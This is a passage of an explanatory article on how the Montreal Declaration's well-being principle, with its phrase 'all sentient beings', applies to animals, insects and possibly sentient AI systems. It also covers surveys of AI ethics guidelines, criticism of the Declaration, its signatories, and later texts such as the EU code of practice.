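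If 9.3 covers animals, much depends on what counts as a decision. A manager who orders the slaughter of every pig above a certain weight has made one, even if machines do the rest. If software picks out unprofitable sows and sends them to slaughter with nobody checking, the software has in effect decided. Hall (2025) argues in *Moral justification requires human agency* that human oversight of slaughter must be visible and constant, which is more than 9.3 requires. A supervisor who approved thousands of deaths from a screen might comply with 9.3 but would hardly meet Hall's standard.

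Human control does not protect the pig, however. Under 1.2, a preference for pork cannot justify harming another sentient being, and under 1.4, harm is allowed only if it brings greater well-being that people could not attain otherwise. Since most people could eat something else, a literal reading seems to rule out AI in ordinary slaughter even when a human makes every decision. A defender could argue that a painless death does not harm an animal with no sense of its future, but fear and rough handling would still count as harm.

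At least one drafter, Gibert, would not have been shocked by this result, although it is so far from existing law that some readers will take it as proof that the drafters meant only humans. In 2022 Gibert and two colleagues initiated GRÉEA's *Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation*, in which almost 550 academics called animal exploitation unjust and morally indefensible. Despite its name, that declaration is separate from the 2018 one, and it is not conclusive evidence of what the whole drafting team meant.

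### Insects, species and ecosystems

The British company Better Origin sells an insect farm in a shipping container, in which AI controls how the insects are fed, grown and killed. The well-being principle applies to these insects only if they feel anything. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, reviewing recent books on the subject by Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo, write that we do not know which entities are conscious or how to test for consciousness.

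The phrase "all sentient beings" provides no rule for beings whose sentience is uncertain. Waiting for proof could let developers ignore insects indefinitely, but they would struggle to do anything if they counted every being that might feel. They could instead weight each being by the probability that it is sentient. A million larvae with a 5 per cent chance of being able to suffer would then count as much as 50,000 larvae known to be sentient. But the 5 per cent is a guess, and with numbers this large almost any guess produces an enormous total. The Declaration's caution principle, which requires people to anticipate harm as far as possible and take appropriate measures, supports a more modest approach. For example, the makers of an insect farm could choose the quickest method of killing without first settling whether larvae feel pain.

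Species and ecosystems have no experiences of their own, so they fall under principle 10, on sustainable development, instead of the well-being principle. Principle 10.3 requires AI hardware and infrastructure to minimise their impact on ecosystems and biodiversity. The two principles can conflict. If conservationists used AI-guided traps to kill introduced rats that were wiping out a rare bird, each rat's suffering would count under the well-being principle. The bird's rarity would matter under principle 10, but it would not give the bird's own well-being extra weight. On the wider reading of 9.3, a person would also have to make the decision to kill. Because the principles are unranked, the conservationists would have to weigh these considerations themselves.

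### A sentient AI system

An AI system that could feel would be a sentient being, so the wording would include it, though the drafters never confirmed this. Some definitions of sentience would exclude it. The Conversation's *Legal categories for animals still divide — and limit — animal rights* defines sentience as a capacity of living beings, but the Declaration has no such restriction. The Declaration reserves responsibility to humans in 9.1, but this does not settle whether the principle could cover an AI system, since a baby is responsible for nothing and still has moral status.

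The reason for including sentient AIs is the same as for including animals. If species is irrelevant to whether suffering matters, it is hard to see why being made of silicon should be relevant. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* uses this reasoning to conclude that possible AIs that differ from humans in no morally relevant respect would deserve similar moral consideration. People who created such AIs might even owe them more than they owe human strangers, much as parents owe more to their children.

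Sub-principle 4.5 discourages the development of AIS that encourage cruelty to robots resembling humans or animals "in appearance or behavior". (The French version covers only robots that both look like humans or animals and seem to act like them.) The drafters attributed no feelings to these robots, and they placed the rule under the solidarity principle, which concerns bonds among people. They were probably worried, as Kant was about cruelty to animals, that people who are cruel to lifelike robots may become crueller to each other.

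A machine can resemble a sentient being without feeling anything. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), Birch describes simple systems that mimic human expressions of pain to help train doctors, and sees no reason to think they feel it. A robot patient of this kind could fall under 4.5 but not the well-being principle. The well-being principle would cover a sentient program with no body, but 4.5 probably would not, because the Declaration treats software and robots as different kinds of AIS.

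There is no agreed test for whether any current AI system is sentient. Large language models learn from human writing, which is full of talk about feelings, so a model's report that it is suffering is weak evidence that it is. Wasserziehr (2025), in *The moral ambiguity of the AI consciousness debate*, adds that the word "consciousness" is ambiguous when people apply it to things that are not alive. This ambiguity matters for the principle because a system that was aware of its surroundings but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would not be sentient in the relevant sense. In the July 2026 Blog of the APA post, the author asks which morally important capacities a system like Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has. The author suggests drawing the line "in pencil" and notes that bioethicists have always had to act before such questions were settled.

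*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* proposes that, in the meantime, developers should avoid building AIs whose moral status is unclear and should design systems that prompt reactions in users that match the system's real status. Rule 2.6 of the Declaration is similar to the second proposal. It opposes imitating human characteristics in ways that could cause confusion between AIS and humans. That rule would stop a chatbot from passing as a person, but it would not stop a chatbot that openly presented itself as a machine from falsely claiming to be in pain.

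*Dangers on both sides* explains that developers can be wrong in either direction about whether a system is sentient. If they wrongly deny that it is, they could harm a being that the principle covers, perhaps in millions of copies. They could also wrongly treat it as sentient and sacrifice the well-being of people and animals for a system that has no well-being.

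## How the principle has been received and used

Researchers who compare AI guidelines have noticed that the well-being principle covers more than humans, and some have recommended it as a model. Organisations that use the Declaration have paid far less attention to this wider scope, and the best-documented tool based on the principle deals only with people.

### Surveys of AI guidelines

The earliest comparison came from the Declaration's own project. Gibert, Mondin and Chicoisne (2018), in *Portrait 2018 des recommandations internationales en éthique de l'IA*, collected 230 ethical recommendations from seven reports by Google, the IEEE, the AI Now Institute, the Asilomar conference, Britain's Royal Society, the French data protection authority and a French government inquiry led by the politician Cédric Villani. The researchers labelled each recommendation with one or more of the seven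 values in the Declaration's preliminary version. Well-being was the most common label and applied to recommendations in every report, but these concerned only human well-being, and none of the reports mentioned animal well-being. Reports that raised environmental issues, such as Villani's, did so from a human-centred point of view.

Gibert and his co-authors accepted that other analysts might have labelled the recommendations differently. Different labels would not change the result for animals, which depends only on whether the reports mention them. The choice of reports matters more, because Gibert and his co-authors left out documents about a single field, such as self-driving cars, and so would have had to leave out guidance on farm technology.

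Gibert and Chicoisne compared the seven reports with the preliminary version of 2017 and called its concern for all sentient beings one of the Declaration's most original elements. Both had helped to write that version, so they were defending their own work, but their account is also unusually clear evidence of what they meant. They described the draft as "pathocentrist", meaning centred on the capacity to suffer, and wrote that it concerns the fate of all *individus* whom AI might affect, not just human beings. If *individus* has the same sense in sub-principle 1.1, the duty to help individuals improve their living conditions and health extends to animals. However, they were writing about the draft, which had no sub-principles.

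Later surveys covered many more documents. *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Owe, 2021) summarises a study by Andrea Owe and Seth Baum of 84 sets of AI principles that Jobin and colleagues had compiled for an earlier survey. *Including animals in ethics applied to AI* (Singer and Tse, 2023) reviewed 72 sets of principles or statements. *Anthropocentrism and Environmental Wellbeing in AI Ethics Standards* (Rigley, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 146 standards published between 2011 and 2021.

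| Survey | Sample | What the researchers looked for | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibert and colleagues | 230 recommendations from 7 reports | animal well-being | none |
| Owe | 84 sets of principles | any attention to non-humans | 8 sets |
| Singer and Tse | 72 principles or statements | discussion of animals | 1 |
| Rigley and colleagues | 146 standards | concern for non-humans, including the environment | 26 per cent, or about 38 |

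The results differ largely because the researchers looked for different things. Rigley and colleagues used the broadest test, which a standard could pass by mentioning the energy use of computers. They also cite a document on automated driving that treats natural landscapes as conditions a car must cope with. Their figure of 26 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how many standards consider animals. A narrower figure is more useful. Among the standards that had core principles, 69 per cent included one for the benefit of humans, while 20 per cent included non-humans in any principle. The surveys are also not fully independent, since Rigley and colleagues took part of their sample from the same collection that Owe and Baum used.

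Only some of these researchers comment on Montréal. Owe quotes the sentence adopted in 2018 as an example of how statements of principles can recognise that non-humans have intrinsic value, or value for their own sake. Owe also proposes going further, with the stronger wording about the "main objective" of AI discussed earlier. Singer and Tse name Serbia's government guidelines as the only document in their sample that discusses animals, so either Montréal was not in the sample or they did not count "all sentient beings" as a discussion of animals. Not counting it would be defensible, because a document can give animals moral status in one phrase without discussing them.

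The Montréal phrase "all sentient beings" can include both animals and machines that might one day be conscious, but both pairs of researchers found that AI ethicists have written more about the machines. In the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, for instance, Owe and Baum found that 38 of 44 chapters gave no attention to non-humans, and the only non-humans given dedicated attention in the other six were AI systems.

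### What writers on animals find missing

*Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) examines how AI applications can perpetuate speciesism, which is discrimination on the basis of species. It begins with the claim that AI ethics is "mute" about the technology's impact on animals, and reports only five known papers in the field that argued for including them. Taken literally, the claim overlooks the Montréal principle, which was more than three years old by then. It is fairer as a description of the research, since the Declaration does not identify any particular way that AI affects animals.

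Bias in how language models describe animals would be hard to challenge under the principle. Suppose a model consistently described pigs as food and dogs as companions. No single answer would make a pig worse off. A critic would have to show that many such answers shape what people buy or how they vote, and that this affects how farmers treat pigs. The principle is easier to apply when an AI system harms animals directly, for example by overheating a barn it ventilates.

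Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) give the most direct assessment, in *AI Ethics Guidelines*. They quote the main sentence and the limit on harm in 1.2, and describe the Declaration as one of a few exceptions to the general neglect of animals. (They date it to 2017 but quote the 2018 wording.) They credit the drafters with putting sentient beings in a core principle, whereas other organisations have mentioned animals only in introductory material.

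Coghlan and colleagues also describe what a good guideline would contain, and the Declaration has only part of it. They want guidelines to acknowledge that many animals are sentient and deserve respect for their own sakes, and to discuss this at enough length to show a sincere commitment. The Declaration implies the first point but never explains that "sentient beings" includes animals. Coghlan and colleagues recommend including examples of AI helping and harming animals, such as software that could replace animal experiments, but the Declaration gives none. They also suggest consulting animal welfare experts and advocacy groups when writing guidelines and putting them into practice. Finally, they suggest creating guardians to oversee AI models and datasets used in fields such as farming and veterinary medicine, a role the Declaration does not include.

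Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. A short note under the well-being principle could state that it covers animals and give a farming example, without changing the principle's wording. Deciding how much an animal's interests count against a person's would be much harder, and the Montréal drafters left that question open. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Owe and Baum also set it aside to argue for the more basic point that non-humans should count at all.

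One objection is that adding animals to voluntary guidelines achieves nothing, or helps companies look ethical without changing what they do. Coghlan and colleagues concede much of this. They cite an experiment in which engineers and students read a code of ethics before answering questions about technology, and reading it had no apparent effect on their answers. They also expect that many companies, perhaps most, will take duties to animals seriously only when the law compels them.

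Their main reply is that people overlook animals so easily that even a reminder has value. They add that staff can hold an employer to a public promise, as Google employees did when they cited the company's pledges to protest its work on Project Maven, a US military AI programme. This is a reasonable argument for guidelines, though it works best when the promises are specific. If a company has pledged not to build weapons, its employees know exactly what to object to. An employee of a Montréal signatory would first have to argue that a product fails to "permit the growth" of some animal's well-being, and would probably do better to rely on 1.2, which plainly refers to harm.

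### Criticism of the Declaration as a whole

Legal scholars and social scientists have criticised the Declaration on broader grounds, mostly unrelated to animals. Their most common criticism is that it is vague and that nobody enforces it. The Declaration has no body that can investigate complaints and impose penalties, as professional bodies can for engineers and lawyers, who also work under broad ethical principles.

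That complaint affects the well-being principle more than most of the other principles. A person whose privacy an AI system has violated may be able to rely on privacy law, whatever the Declaration's status. A caged hen has much less legal protection because of the farming exemption in Québec's animal welfare act, so a voluntary commitment may be all it has.

Critics also fault the drafting process. They say the organisers relied on computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers, and left out fields with a long record of criticising technology, such as disability studies and science and technology studies. They add that the published record contains too little about who took part and how much room there was for dissent. This matters for the well-being principle because the drafters chose its scope before the public consultation began. None of the written submissions challenged that choice,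 but an open debate would have given it stronger support.

Another criticism is that the drafters separated artificial from human intelligence too sharply, when decisions come from software, staff and institutions together. This mainly concerns the principles on responsibility and democratic participation, but it partly applies to farming too. A chicken's welfare depends on the cage, the farmer and the monitoring software together, so a developer who considered only the software could miss most of the harm.

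The well-being principle covers the use of AI as well as its development, so it has applied since 2018 to systems already in use in barns and hospitals. The complaint that the Declaration treats the harms of AI as a future problem therefore applies less to this principle, although the workshop scenarios were set in 2025.

Some critics object to the words "sentient beings" themselves, because they fear that a line between the sentient and the non-sentient could become a way of ranking people. They connect the phrase with longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority) and with transhumanism, and they argue that some leading transhumanists hold views close to eugenics. They also ask who decides which "superior well-being" is enough to justify ill-being under 1.4.

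The text gives little support to the fear that the principle ranks people. Infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities are sentient, and the drafters rejected intelligence as a measure of moral worth in the 2017 preamble. In 1.4, "superior well-being" means more well-being, not the well-being of superior beings. A person who had permanently lost all capacity for experience might fall outside the principle, and any protection would then have to come from the other principles, such as the equity principle's ban on discrimination.

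The Declaration does not specify who decides under 1.4. On the aggregate reading, a company could impose a loss on a few people or animals after making its own estimate of everyone else's gain. Neither those who lose nor anyone acting for them would have a right to check that estimate.

### Signatories and practice

Organisations continue to sign the Declaration. Its list of signatories, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, has 306 entries, up from 277 in an earlier copy. The earlier copy included both "Prologue.AI" and "Prologue AI", so the number of separate organisations may be slightly lower. Signatories include Montréal's university hospital centre, the National Research Council of Canada, the Quebec Liberal Party and the Munich embassy of Užupis, a neighbourhood of Vilnius that has declared itself a republic.

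The best evidence of how signatories understand the well-being principle comes from Bretel (2023), *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, since a signature alone reveals little. Bretel contacted nearly 150 signatories and interviewed about ten. Some had signed after painful experiences such as harassment, bereavement or identity theft. Many had little to do with computing and treated the Declaration as a general code of ethics. They discussed well-being in terms of health, especially preventive medicine and the anxiety that a false positive can cause a patient. One respondent wanted to widen participation "to include the biosphere", but as part of sustainable development.

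Bretel does not report anyone applying the principle to animals. This is only modest evidence that signatories ignore animals, because the interviews were few and focused on responsibility. Bretel also concludes that the Declaration's concepts do not need updating, but this is not an outsider's judgement, since Dilhac was one of the study's supervisors.

The clearest example of the principle in practical form is the *Ethical reflection guide on AIS*, a questionnaire for teams that design or manage AI systems. Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux (2021) wrote it for Obvia, a Québec research network on the social effects of AI, which issued an English translation in October 2025. The guide turns each of the Declaration's ten principles into questions with answers ranging from "a lot" to "no", followed by space to suggest improvements.

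The well-being page opens with the full Montréal sentence, including "all sentient beings", followed by five questions. Four are about whether the system can improve the socio-economic conditions, physical health, psychological health or working conditions of "your clients or users", and the fifth is about whether it can affect their stress or anxiety. None is about non-human beings. Biodiversity appears only under sustainable development, and the questions on responsibility cover human control of decisions in general but do not mention the decision to kill.

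The restriction to clients and users excludes many humans too. A team building a navigation app could complete the well-being page without considering the residents of the streets it sends traffic through. A company selling a monitoring system to dairy farmers would consider whether the system reduced the farmer's stress, but not the cow's. The guide also has no question on the exception in 1.4, so a team would not have to explain why one group should suffer for another's benefit. Replacing "your clients or users" with "anyone your system affects, human or animal" would correct much of this. The change would fit Marchildon and colleagues' plan to keep revising the guide in response to users' experience.

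Other projects connected with the Declaration have also concentrated on people, which is sensible because the document is mostly about people. The Montréal Declaration website describes a model code of ethics for professionals in health care and human relations, which Marco Laverdière and Catherine Régis published in 2023. It also describes a project on access to AI for people with disabilities, with a grant of $13,276, and a theatre play about responsible AI.

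So far, there is no documented case of an organisation changing an AI system to benefit animals because of the well-being principle. The 2022 Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation, which Gibert co-initiated, is a separate text.

### Later documents

Some later guidelines mention animals, usually in weaker terms. Coghlan and colleagues describe the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 2019, in which preventing harm includes considering "all living beings". That phrase is broader than Montréal's because it includes plants, but the duty is weaker because a developer can consider an animal's interests without acting on them.

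UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) mentions animal welfare in its preamble as something AI may affect, but does not include it among its four core values. The nearest core value is the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems. Under the Montréal principle, the suffering of a single hen is a reason to change a system. That case is harder to make from UNESCO's core values, because a farm could treat its hens badly without damaging any ecosystem.

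Serbia's 2023 guidelines, the exception that Singer and Tse found, come closer to the Montréal principle. They call for AI systems to be in harmony with the well-being of humans, animals and the environment. They name animals explicitly, whereas the Montréal Declaration leaves readers to work out what "sentient" covers. But "in harmony with" is a looser standard than the Declaration's requirement that AI permit the growth of well-being, and the Serbian list does not clearly cover a sentient machine.

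The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes environmental protection among its aims but, according to Coghlan and colleagues, does not mention animals. A voluntary code of practice that followed in 2025 partly makes up for this. It helps companies that make general-purpose AI models comply with the Act, and it gives risks to "non-human welfare" as an example of the systemic risks these companies should identify.

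Unlike the Declaration, the code is linked to binding law, but its scope is narrower. It treats non-human welfare as something to protect from risk, while the Montréal principle requires that well-being be able to grow. The code also applies to makers of general-purpose models, so a firm selling specialised camera software for chicken sheds would normally fall outside the code but within the Montréal principle.

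None of this is evidence that Montréal influenced the later texts. Coghlan and colleagues trace the phrase in the EU code to the Commission's own 2019 guidelines and to advocates who used them to argue, during the drafting, that the code should cover risks to animals. The principle's visible influence has been on scholars such as Owe and Coghlan, who quote it when they argue that other guidelines should include animals.
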